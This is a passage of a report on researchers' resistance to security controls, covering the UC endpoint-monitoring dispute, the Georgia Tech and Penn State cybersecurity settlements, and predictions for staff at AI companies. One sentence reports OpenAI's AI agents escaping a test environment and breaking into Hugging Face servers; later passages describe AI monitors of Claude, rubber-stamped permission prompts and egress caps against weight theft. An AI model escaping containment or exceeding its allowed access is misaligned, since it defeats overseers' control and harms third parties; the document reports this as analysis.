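| All of UC | October 2025 | Over 90% | Compliance with cybersecurity requirements, as reported by campus information officers |

These figures don't measure how many professors agreed to the software. Berkeley reached 70% by adding EDR to its standard software package, and Irvine planned to install Trellix remotely on existing computers, so many people may have had the software without choosing to. Berkeley's representative reported that worries grew as more people learned of it, and by December the campus described its rollout as slow.

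Consultation seems to have helped. Merced's information officer consulted faculty widely, and Santa Cruz involved them from the beginning and granted exceptions. Both campuses later reported a smoother introduction than others. San Diego's information officer attended every meeting of the local faculty committee, which the campus credited with building trust and limiting resistance. UCLA's own IT administrators described it as the least compliant campus, and communication there between the faculty committee and the information office had broken down.

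But other differences could explain much of this. Merced gave priority to staff and administrators when it introduced EDR, so fewer faculty may have encountered the software early on. Santa Cruz had planned to enforce the rules through personnel action. Nobody compared similar departments with and without consultation, or surveyed a random sample of faculty.

The organised opponents were numerous enough to win a vote, but they may not have been typical. People who did not mind the software, or who intended to avoid it quietly, had little reason to sign anything. In April 2025 the computing committee heard that some faculty were moving their work to personal computers and off the campus network as a "precaution".

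This kind of avoidance can make compliance look better. Suppose a campus has 1,000 computers on its network and 700 of them run EDR. If the owners of 200 unprotected computers disconnect them and work off the network, 700 of the remaining 800 are protected. The installation rate rises from 70% to 87.5% with no new installations, and the university can no longer see the machines those owners use.

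## Defence research rules and the Georgia Tech case

The University of California chose its own monitoring software and could exempt people from it. Universities that do research for the US Department of Defense have less choice because their contracts require many of the controls. A university can be sued for fraud if it bills the government while knowingly ignoring them. The government says that a cybersecurity laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) refused for two years to install antivirus software, and that university leaders allowed it to refuse. The laboratory gave in within days when the university froze its contract money.

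### What the Pentagon requires

NIST SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). Defence contracts that involve CUI make them compulsory, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), the government's case against Georgia Tech, explains the rules in detail. A contractor that has not yet met a requirement needs a written plan with a date for meeting it. Contractors can also ask to skip a requirement that does not apply to them, or to replace it with something equally effective. The Department of Defense's chief information officer decides these requests, so a university cannot exempt itself.

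Each system that holds CUI needs a system security plan, which describes the system and how it meets the requirements. The contractor uses the plan to score the system, starting from a perfect score of 110 and subtracting points for each unmet requirement, with larger deductions for more serious gaps. Since December 2020, contractors have needed a score on file for every relevant system before they can win a contract.

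A laboratory that meets every requirement except the three that most directly concern antivirus software scores 97. It loses five points for having no protection against malicious code, five for not updating that protection and three for not scanning files. A laboratory without a system security plan gets no score. The method therefore penalises a missing document more heavily than missing antivirus software, which is partly reasonable because assessors cannot check a system that has not been described.

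Most contractors score themselves, because the Pentagon cannot inspect about 220,000 of them every three years. From 10 November 2026, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme the Pentagon established in 2019, would have required many contractors to have an independent assessor certify that they met SP 800-171. The Pentagon suspended this requirement in July 2026, after government research suggested it would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

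The suspension left the security requirements in place. Contractors must still protect CUI (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). The Pentagon kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*) and can also carry out its own evaluations.

Contractors and others sent the Pentagon more than 1,100 responses about the programme, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Some organisations had probably already paid for certification, which may explain why support was not higher. In late October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

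### How the laboratory avoided antivirus software

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab researches cybersecurity, including how to identify the people behind cyberattacks. In late 2016 it began work on a contract with the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The invoices eventually totalled $21.9 million. The government's account of what happened next is based largely on emails and sworn testimony, but no court ruled on it. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the non-profit that signs the university's research contracts, denies the allegations.

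The laboratory had no system security plan for the first three years of the contract. The former head of Georgia Tech's compliance team testified that there was "no enforcement" of the security rules at the university for at least a couple of years. In August 2019 a senior contracts official pointed out that the laboratory needed a plan, and a compliance specialist began working on one. University policy required antivirus software on every desktop and laptop that might hold CUI, unless installing it was too difficult or impractical.

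The specialist suggested that the laboratory install the software. On 22 November 2019 the laboratory's head of IT replied that the professor in charge had not been receptive. The professor then wrote to the specialist that an antivirus agent was "a nonstarter".

The U.S. Department of Justice says researchers found the rules burdensome, but its complaint gives no technical reason for the refusal to install antivirus software. There may have been one, because antivirus software can delete samples of malicious code that security researchers want to study, and it needs the kind of broad access that University of California faculty objected to. However, the laboratory's head of IT testified that only the professor's opposition prevented the installation.

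According to the compliance specialist, "executive leadership" put pressure on the compliance team, which then let the laboratory use other measures in place of antivirus software, such as the university's network firewall. The specialist thought this was not a reasonable substitute. University policy allowed substitutes only where antivirus software was impractical, and the government argued that it was practical here. Nobody asked the Defense Department's chief information officer for an exemption or told the department that the laboratory had no antivirus software.

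The laboratory's head of IT had assumed that the substitute, the university's firewall, scanned traffic for viruses, but later learned that this feature was off. A simple test might have revealed this two years earlier. Researchers could also take their laptops out of the laboratory, and even with scanning on, the firewall would have missed infections picked up elsewhere.

The security plan finally took effect in February 2020. At the direction of laboratory staff, it covered the servers and the professor's laptop but left out most other desktops and laptops, so its requirements for passcodes, two-factor login and activity logs did not apply to them. People used those machines to connect to the servers, and an intruder who controlled one could have seen whatever its user saw. Leaving machines out of a plan makes compliance look better without protecting anything, much as disconnecting unprotected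 laptops can raise a campus's installation rate.

Former employees told the government that Georgia Tech treated researchers who won large contracts like "star quarterbacks". The Georgia Tech Research Corporation signed more than $423 million in government contracts in 2022. One former employee described a culture of "somebody up the line is going to overturn me", in which people might as well ignore the policy. Compliance staff who always expect to be overruled will probably stop raising objections, so the number of recorded disputes could fall while compliance gets worse.

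The arrangement ended in December 2021, after two members of the university's cybersecurity team discovered that the laboratory had no antivirus software. They told the contracts official, who warned senior colleagues on 3 December that Georgia Tech risked making a false claim if it kept billing the government. By 6 December the accounting office had frozen spending on the contract. By the evening of 9 December the university's standard antivirus software was on the laboratory's machines.

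The cost-benefit account of compliance explains this well. For two years a penalty had been a remote possibility, and it would have fallen mainly on the university. The freeze was certain and immediate, and it affected the laboratory's own money. A principled objection might have lasted longer or led to a public protest. But the contract was due to end that month, so agreeing to the software may also have been a smaller concession than in 2019.

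### A score for a system that did not exist

In late 2020, Georgia Tech's contracts office told the compliance team that the university needed to report a security score for the whole campus. The campus had hundreds of separate IT systems, including one in nearly every laboratory, and the team's head later testified that scoring them together was "beyond impossible".

The team instead wrote a model plan for an imaginary laboratory that used all of the university's standard security tools. The plan scored 98 out of 110. On 3 December 2020 two staff members submitted that score to the Defense Department, labelled as covering the whole "enterprise", and the Astrolavos Lab never had a score of its own.

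The score of 98 was based on a model plan and did not describe any real system. A model plan is sensible because each laboratory can adapt it instead of starting from nothing, but the university's former security chief testified that nearly every laboratory's plan departed from the model in at least one way. The contracts official had warned colleagues that the government would take 98 as Georgia Tech's overall score.

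The government alleged that the university submitted the score because it wanted the contract money. The university may also have wanted to avoid work, since an honest report would have required staff to examine each laboratory and record its gaps. The complaint mentions no minimum score for winning a contract, so a low but honest score might have been enough.

The Pentagon asked for a separate score for each relevant system, which suited Georgia Tech's many independent laboratories. Universities often complain, with some justification, that security rules assume a single company network, but that complaint does not apply here. A later security chief testified that nothing technical prevented the university from providing these scores.

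### The lawsuit and the settlement

Christopher Craig, who had managed the university's cybersecurity team, and Kyle Koza, a senior security engineer on the team, sued in July 2022. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money it recovers. The government joined the case in February 2024 and filed its own complaint that August. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* put much of the blame on the university for approving the laboratory's refusal.

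The government had to show that Georgia Tech's claims for payment were false, that the university knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. The government did not have to show that anyone had stolen data, and did not allege this. A university can therefore be liable for poor security that has caused no known harm.

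Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the security rules did not apply to its research contracts (Wilson, 2024, *Ga. Tech Says No Basis For Feds' Cybersecurity FCA Suit*). The university said it was doing fundamental research, whose results researchers can normally publish (Arnold & Porter, 2025, *School's Back in Session*). It also argued that the government had not properly alleged falsity, knowledge or materiality. The government replied that "common sense alone" made the security requirements material, partly because the contracts were for research into stopping cyberattacks.

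A Georgia Tech spokesperson gave a similar defence in The Record's *DOJ joins suit against Georgia Tech over cybersecurity failures with Defense Department*, saying the government had told the university that the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions and had itself publicised the findings.

The emails and messages in the government's complaint make it hard to accept that the first contract involved no restricted information. The professor refused to share presentation slides with colleagues because they needed the Pentagon's permission to see them. As the contract was ending, the head of IT listed eight machines that the laboratory needed to wipe because they held CUI.

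The second contract began in October 2022 as fundamental research, but a month later the parties added restricted work because the laboratory had asked for access to protected information. In August 2023 the professor signed a document stating that the contract involved no CUI, and the government alleged that the professor knew this was false. The Purdue survey showed that many researchers are confused about CUI, but it would be harder to argue that this laboratory was confused, because it had asked for the protected information.

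The two sides settled in September 2025, before the court ruled on any of this. The research corporation agreed to pay $875,000, of which Craig and Koza received $201,250, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. In the department's *Settlement Agreement*, the corporation does not admit liability and "strictly denies" the allegations. The agreement does not protect individuals from separate legal action.

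The government had paid about $19.5 million on the two contracts during the periods in dispute, and the settlement was roughly 4.5% of that. Half of the settlement was restitution. The law allows triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, so Georgia Tech paid much less than it might have if it had lost at trial, although it also had legal costs.

Arnold & Porter counted this as the government's fourteenth settlement over contractors' cybersecurity since it began a campaign of such cases in 2021. Unlike the others, Georgia Tech contested its case in court before settling. Because these cases settled, judges have had little chance to decide how far the rules apply to academic research, and universities remain unsure.

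### Penn State's settlement

A year earlier, in October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to a larger settlement of $1.25 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Penn State Settles for $1.25M Over Cybersecurity Violations* reports that the alleged violations involved 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA from 2018 to 2023. The whistleblower, Matthew Decker, had been chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory. The Justice Department announced that he would receive $250,000. Penn State did not admit wrongdoing.

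Decker mainly accused Penn State of submitting false self-assessments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Again, nobody alleged a break-in. Penn State had told the government that it lacked some of the required controls. The alleged fraud was that it misrepresented when it would introduce them and then did not carry out its plans.

Georgia Tech is much better evidence of resistance by researchers than Penn State, because published summaries of the Penn State case do not describe a scientist refusing a control. Penn State may simply have promised more than its staff could deliver, like the smaller science projects that could not carry out Trusted CI's recommendations. Its case is better evidence of the gap between a written plan and the work it describes.

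In both cases the government relied on insiders who could tell that the reports were wrong. An outside assessor would probably have caught the Georgia Tech score by asking to see the system it described. Now that the Pentagon has suspended outside certification, it depends more on honest self-assessments, its own inspections and insiders like Craig, Koza and Decker.

This gives security staff some power when university leaders overrule them, since they can take the dispute to court and may be paid for it. It could also make scientists more careful about what they tell those staff. Neither settlement shows how often that happens.

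### The cost of the paperwork

EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, sent the Pentagon its criticisms of CMMC on 14 August 2026. One of the main criticisms, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026), was that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Universities have to maintain security plans, plans for fixing gaps and overlapping policies, and continually collect evidence for audits. EDUCAUSE argued that they could reduce more risk by spending some of that money on security measures instead.

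This is plausible, but Cummings gives no figures to support it. The COGR survey on NIH's similar rule suggests a smaller burden, since universities spent roughly half as much on preparation and training as on IT. However, the survey did not count documentation separately, and some of the IT spending may have paid staff to write plans and collect evidence.

Some paperwork is also useful. Writing a plan forced the Astrolavos Lab to consider antivirus software, although it then found a way to avoid installing any. The model plan and its score show how paperwork can go wrong, because the university described in detail a laboratory that did not exist. More documents would not have helped unless someone compared them with the actual computers.

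EDUCAUSE also objected that some requirements assume an organisation runs its own machines. Many universities and small companies use cloud services, so they may need information from their supplier to meet a requirement, or may be unable to meet it. Universities often do defence research in buildings also used for teaching and for collaborations with other institutions and countries, which makes it harder to isolate than work in a contractor's office.

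Another complaint was that Pentagon officials put CUI rules into contracts that do not involve CUI. EDUCAUSE wants better training for those officials. The Pentagon has acknowledged industry's concerns about inconsistent CUI labels, according to SC Media. Clearer labels would help honest researchers and make it harder for others to claim they were confused.

EDUCAUSE expects that the Pentagon may rely more on self-assessment, enforced by the threat of False Claims Act lawsuits. That would save universities from preparing for outside assessors but would increase their legal risk. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for organisations that have followed published guidance and documented reasonable efforts to comply.

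A safe harbour could encourage universities to report their gaps honestly, since they would have less to fear from a low score. It would probably not have protected Georgia Tech if the government is right that the university granted its own exemption and reported a score for a system that did not exist. It would also do little to reduce paperwork, since an organisation would need documents to prove that it had tried. A good version might require a short record of each decision and who approved it, along with evidence that any substitute control worked.

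### Lighter rules for ordinary research

Most federally funded research involves neither defence contracts nor CUI. The much lighter requirements that the government is developing for this work began with National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021. The memorandum directed funding agencies to require research security programmes at institutions that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research funding. The programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export control training.

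An early proposal for the cybersecurity part would essentially have applied the government's basic safeguards for contract information to university research, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements*. The White House science office's July 2024 guidance was more flexible. It told agencies to require universities to certify that they would run a cybersecurity programme "consistent with" a NIST resource, Interagency Report 8481. Universities would have a year from publication of the final version to comply.

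The 2023 draft of the report, NIST's *Cybersecurity for Research*, presents findings about the risks universities face and "possible paths forward" rather than a set of rules. EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) points out that neither NIST nor the White House explained how to tell whether a programme is consistent with the report. Universities could have to certify that they follow its advice, even though the law that provides for these resources, *42 U.S.C. § 18935*, makes their use voluntary.

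Because the certificate is so vague, a careful university may overspend in case an agency interprets the words strictly, while a careless one can claim that almost anything is consistent. The original timetable COGR set out ran until July 2026, but by late November the government had not confirmed the final requirements.

EDUCAUSE and the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of research institutions and federal agencies that works to reduce the administrative burden of grants, tried to fill the gap. Between May 2025 and February 2026 they wrote a set of practices with comments from their members. They kept the document private while the government discussed it, then published it after agencies asked them to in October 2026.

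Under these practices, each university writes a plan that explains at a high level:

- who is responsible for what in research cybersecurity
- how the university manages security risks in federally funded research
- how it might best use the NSF Critical Controls Set, a list of 14 controls

The university reviews the plan at least every three years and after a serious incident or a major change to a system. The 14 controls come from SP 800-171 and a longer NIST list. SP 800-171 has 110 controls, about eight times as many, though the number of controls is only a rough guide to the work involved.

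Under the practices, universities should also get a pledge from each PI who applies for a federal grant that the whole research team understands its responsibilities under the plan and will carry them out. This puts the responsibility on the person who usually has the most control over a laboratory's computers. A PI who has signed the pledge would find it harder to claim that someone else is responsible for a control.

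On the other hand, PIs sign the pledge while hurrying to submit a proposal, so many will probably not read the plan first. According to the government, the professor at Georgia Tech signed a false statement about CUI. The pledge would be more effective if the university also checked a few laboratories each year and could pause spending at any that ignored the plan. The freeze at Georgia Tech suggests that a pause would get researchers' attention, although a university that depends on its star researchers may be reluctant to impose one.

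Some institutions are already preparing. Cimmer (2026), in *Call for Participation*, invited organisations with at least $50 million in federal research funding to join a Trusted CI group that would meet from July to December 2026. Members assess their security programmes and their use of controls drawn from the NSF set. The workshops and other work take up to 66 hours, which is modest for a large university but doesn't include time to fix the problems the assessment finds.

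The various rules had very different legal force at the end of November 2026:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| SP 800-171 in defence contracts that involve CUI | Binding |
| CMMC self-assessments | Binding where a contract requires them |
| CMMC certification by outside assessors | Suspended since July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity requirements under NSPM-33 | Not final; universities are waiting for official confirmation |
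| NIST IR 8481 | Advice, with no list of requirements |
| FDP/EDUCAUSE practices, including the 14 controls and the PI pledge | Voluntary under NSPM-33 so far |

The FDP/EDUCAUSE practices could become compulsory fairly soon, because the federal group that drafts the shared requirements has recommended them. If agencies adopt them as written, universities will have considerable freedom in how they apply the 14 controls. That should reduce conflict with scientists, but an influential PI could also use that freedom to negotiate an exemption like the one at Georgia Tech.

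## What the academic record predicts for research staff at AI companies

Senior researchers at AI companies may also want exemptions, and a company that grants exemptions could lose its most valuable asset. The leading companies already impose restrictions on their research staff that most university scientists face only if they handle medical records or defence data. There is little direct evidence of how those staff have reacted, so the academic record is one of the better guides to what they will do. It applies much better to some controls than to others.

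### What the companies ask of their researchers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that this model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic therefore added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to model weights has to:

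- log in with a physical security key
- give a reason
- get a second person's approval at the time of the request
- finish before the permission expires

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft. Employees' devices run only approved programs and have endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs. At that rate, a ten-person science project would have half a security specialist, about ten times what the Department of Energy figure implied.

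Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists further limits. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Even with valid login details, nobody can use the most sensitive systems from an unapproved network.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a security hardening effort in early April that took priority over other work where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

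Anthropic also plans to monitor its staff more closely. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, a state it calls "eyes on everything" in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

OpenAI has taken similar steps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. According to that report, OpenAI had introduced "tenting", in which only approved members of a project can see its code and data or discuss it. It also required fingerprint scans to enter some laboratories, blocked internet connections by default and kept some systems disconnected from outside networks.

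In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The following month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

These controls mainly protect against outsiders who take over a researcher's account or laptop, so they depend on researchers using them properly. They are not designed to stop a determined researcher. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its current protections cover, and defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Many of its researchers presumably fit that description.

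### How staff have reacted

The published evidence on how AI company staff view security consists of a few anonymous remarks, what companies choose to disclose, and disputes that were mostly about something other than protecting model weights. Staff who like their employer's security have no reason to talk to journalists, and those who dislike it may fear losing their jobs if they do.

The clearest complaint about security comes from OpenAI, where tenting reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person said it "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing", but added that over time more people were getting access to the specific things they needed. The Alan Turing Institute's tiers were meant to avoid this all-or-nothing choice. OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction, though one anonymous account is weak evidence.

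Anthropic's February report contains some evidence of how staff respond to monitoring. An AI supervisor checks a sample of what Claude does when it writes code for employees. The monitoring covers more than 90% of staff, and a "fairly small minority" opted out, for example because they worked with customers' data that the monitor could not yet keep private. The supervisor flags around 10,000 items a week. Software filters and summarises them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This system monitors the AI more than the employee, which may be one reason so few opted out.

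According to the same report, Claude's permission prompts work badly as a control. Claude asks before running many commands, but most employees automatically approve code changes and simple commands. Human review of the rest appears weak because reviewers so rarely find anything malicious. Security warnings similarly overwhelmed some developers of scientific software.

Meta had a much more public dispute in 2026, when it began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to collect training data for AI agents. This was not a security control. *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (The Next Web, 2026) describes flyers in several US offices and a union drive in Britain. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition, about 2% of the workforce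 judging by the size of the layoffs Meta was making at the time.

Meta kept the programme but let employees pause it for 30 minutes at a time. It let some groups opt out entirely, including people who regularly handle sensitive information, and worked on the software after complaints that it drained laptop batteries. The complaints about privacy and performance closely resemble those at the University of California (UC). Meta's staff had other reasons to be angry, since the company was asking them to train software that might replace them while it cut about 8,000 jobs.

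People have also lost their jobs over rules about information. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three said that they had put safety ahead of the company's interests. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers feared that colleagues would be less willing to disagree openly.

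### How far the comparison holds

AI researchers resemble computational scientists in several ways that make them likely to work around security controls. They can write a script to keep a session open or move files by an unusual route. They are under pressure to get results before a rival does. Many trained at universities, where they got used to sharing code and discussing unfinished work with friends at other institutions. A few are as hard to replace as a professor with a large grant, and competitors would gladly hire them.

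The workplaces differ in other respects:

| | Universities | AI companies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | Researchers often buy their own with grant money | The employer owns and configures them | Fewer disputes about personal laptops, and fewer places to move work to |
| **Authority** | Split between campuses, funders and principal investigators | One management | Faster enforcement |
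| **Secrecy** | Usually gets in the way of publishing | Protects the firm's products | Easier to justify, except to people who want to publish |
| **Collective voice** | Elected senates with published minutes | Petitions, open letters and occasionally unions | Objections are harder for outsiders to see |

Secrecy will still bother some people, even when the controls are convenient. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI amid accusations that it was suppressing research on the harms of AI.

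Shares in the company give researchers a personal reason to protect it. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $5 million, and a theft of the weights would reduce their value by 10%, or $500,000. In the earlier example, eight 15-second logins a day took about 7.3 hours a year. If the researcher values that time at $500 an hour, the logins cost $3,650 and are worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of a theft by about 0.7 percentage points. The cluster user in the earlier example needed a cut of 18 points. Equity therefore narrows the gap between private and shared interests considerably, but 0.7 points is still a large reduction to expect from one person's login habits. These numbers are invented, and newer employees may hold far fewer shares.

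Many AI researchers also believe their work is dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. By contrast, only a minority of respondents at Brigham Young University worried about break-ins to their accounts.

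This belief should make strict controls easier to accept, much as operators at large science facilities accept safety rules because they can picture the accidents those rules are meant to prevent. But someone who fears what a model might do on its own may not worry about someone stealing it, and might also see a secrecy rule as a way to hide problems from the public.

The biggest difference is that AI agents now do much of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. Repeated logins are no burden to an agent, but the person supervising it might give it broad, lasting access to avoid interruptions. The closest academic parallel is the overnight job that needs a stored credential. A researcher with 50 agents could grant too much access 50 times, and no study of campus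 logins covers anything like that.

### Speed and talent

Some evidence supports the fear that strict security will slow a company down. OpenAI's compartments reportedly slowed its work. Anthropic paused most new product features while it hardened its security, and in May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Research on employees elsewhere suggests that people who run out of patience with security eventually stop working with outsiders, or leave.

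Small delays can also matter in a race. Suppose AI assistance makes research at two companies 1.5 times as fast, and one of them adopts controls that reduce its speed by 15%. That company still works about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI, so its staff may feel they are making excellent progress, but its rival is about 18% faster. Managers could reasonably worry about this even if none of their researchers complained.

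Others expect researchers to adapt if the tools are good, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic says its extra code reviews did not significantly reduce engineering speed, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. The company gave no measurements for this assessment, but the method is plausible. Drop-in sessions helped SciNet's users change to SSH keys, and the Science DMZ gave physicists faster transfers as well as a different kind of security.

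Both sides could be right about different controls. Using a hardware key takes seconds, and a company can easily make it pleasant. A rule that stops two teams from discussing their work removes something the researchers valued, and the company can't restore it with better software. The departures and dismissals described above were about publishing and disclosure. They are not evidence that researchers leave because of login keys or egress caps, although a researcher who left for that reason might never say so publicly.

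A company's competitors also affect how likely strict security is to drive researchers away. A dissatisfied researcher can move if one company is much stricter than the others, but moving achieves little if they all adopt similar controls. Professors likewise had little to gain by moving to avoid two-factor login once most universities required it.

### Five predictions

The predictions below are about research staff who work with the weights of a company's most capable models. The thresholds are rough choices, but they make the predictions testable.

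#### Login keys

Nearly all researchers will use hardware keys without organised resistance, and most of their complaints will be about losing access. At Carnegie Mellon and Brigham Young, people kept using two-factor login even when they found it annoying, and those who had lost access disliked it most.

This should transfer well. A company has one login system, can hand out spare keys and can afford a helpdesk that answers quickly, whereas a scientist may need separate second factors for several computing centres. Staff may be less willing to accept hourly logins, which add up to eight in an eight-hour day, as in the earlier example, and may interrupt people in the middle of a difficult task.

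The academic record is less helpful on approval by a second person. The nearest equivalent is probably the Turing's referee, who reviews code before it enters a secure environment, but nobody has measured how carefully referees do this. At an AI company, the second person is likely to often be a colleague who trusts the researcher and has other work to do. Given how readily Anthropic's employees approve Claude's commands, approving routine requests will probably become a formality. Requiring approval would still make a stolen account less useful, because a thief would have to deceive a second person, and an unexpected request at 3 a.m. might stand out.

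The prediction about keys is wrong if more than 5% of these researchers still have an exemption a year after the keys become compulsory, or if a sizeable group publicly refuses to use them. A company could test the prediction about approvals by occasionally sending requests with poor reasons. If colleagues reject as many of these after a year as they did in the first month, approval has not become a formality.

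#### Device monitoring

Researchers will mostly accept security software on company laptops, but many will object openly if the company uses the software's records for other purposes, such as judging performance or finding out who spoke to a journalist. This prediction is based mainly on the UC dispute, in which faculty objected to software on personal computers, secret rules about which machines it covered, and the possibility that outsiders could obtain the records.

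The academic record is only a partial guide to AI companies. A company that supplies every laptop avoids the complaint about personal machines, and its staff generally expect some monitoring at work. Anthropic also shares the unredacted version of its security roadmap with all full-time employees, so they have less reason to complain about secret rules. But the Meta protest was about company devices, and employees still complained about the personal data on them.

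Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan will be a good test because it is meant to identify concerning behaviour by people, not only malicious software. An employee who worries about safety might wonder whether talking to an outside evaluator would count as concerning. Clear limits on who can search the records, and for what, would probably help. A reviewer elected by staff could check that managers follow these limits, an arrangement similar to the faculty oversight that one expert proposed at UC.

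Monitoring may also move conversations to personal phones, where the company cannot see them. Some UC faculty moved their work off the university's network. AI researchers could not easily do the same with their experiments, but they could stop discussing their doubts on company systems, and those doubts may be what a safety-conscious employer most needs to hear.

The first part of the prediction is wrong if staff organise against monitoring that has a published scope and serves only security. The second part is wrong if a company uses the monitoring records to discipline staff for unrelated reasons, the staff know about it, and few of them mind. A lack of complaints would not be enough to show that few mind, since people who fear dismissal also keep quiet. An anonymous survey by an outside body would be much better evidence.

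#### Egress caps

Caps on outgoing data will cause little resentment, but blocking internet access by default will cause much more. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company wants stealing them to take at least 30 days, it can allow about 67 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, or roughly 6 megabits per second. Split equally among 500 researchers, that is about 130 megabytes each per day, which is plenty for graphs, tables and text. But sending a 50-gigabyte dataset to a collaborator would use up most of the whole company's limit for the day.

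Campus firewalls slowed down scientists' transfers, but AI researchers mostly keep their large files inside the company, so a cap on outgoing data should burden them much less. Approved transfers between the company's own data centres would need a separate, well-guarded route. Even with the cap, a thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only about a week to steal them, and the algorithms behind a model might fit in a document too short for any cap to delay.

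Blocked connections are more of a nuisance because they cut programmers off from public software libraries. An AI company can keep internal copies, as the Turing does, but it will need to update them quickly. Agents increase the demand for packages, since they can try to install dozens in a short time without supervision.

It would count against the prediction if ordinary research traffic regularly reached a cap on outgoing transfers low enough to make theft take a month, or if a helpdesk received more complaints about slow outgoing transfers than about blocked downloads. Anthropic called its first caps preliminary and expected to lower them over time. If it abandoned that plan because the caps were hurting research, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

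#### Sealed environments

Researchers will work in a sealed environment when it is the only place they can use the best model, but they will move whatever work they can to smaller models outside it. How much they move will depend mainly on how good the tools inside it are. UK Biobank's users accepted its platform largely because they had no other way to get the data, whereas universities have much less control over data that researchers collect themselves.

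The first half should transfer well, because a company can withhold its weights as effectively as a hospital can withhold patient records. The second half is less certain to transfer, because some questions can be answered only with the largest models, and a manager can assign people to those questions. A company can also run a capable AI assistant inside the sealed environment, which no university could do in 2019. If the assistant works as well there as outside, researchers may miss the internet much less.

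Results will still have to leave the environment. A reviewer can tell at a glance that a small graph does not contain terabytes of weights. Deciding whether the graph reveals a valuable training method takes expertise, and the people who have it are usually busy with their own research. Companies that insist on this expert review can expect the same delays that occur in secure environments for medical data.

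By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and run its own workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose. The public version of its roadmap includes no figure for the loss. The company plans to isolate some inference systems, which run finished models, soon. These systems probably change less from day to day than research does, so isolating them successfully would not show that researchers can work comfortably in isolation.

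A company could test the prediction by comparing how its researchers divide their time before and after it seals off its largest models. The prediction is wrong if the tools inside the sealed environment are clearly worse but researchers do no more work on smaller models than before. It is also wrong if teams with good tools move their work out of the environment at the same rate as teams with poor ones, because tool quality would then matter less than the academic evidence suggests.

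#### Exemptions for senior researchers

Some senior researchers will get exemptions that junior colleagues doing the same work do not, usually through an executive rather than the security team. The main precedent is Georgia Tech, where leaders reportedly pressed compliance staff to accommodate a professor who brought in large contracts. Purdue's out-of-date security exceptions suggest a less visible form of the same problem.

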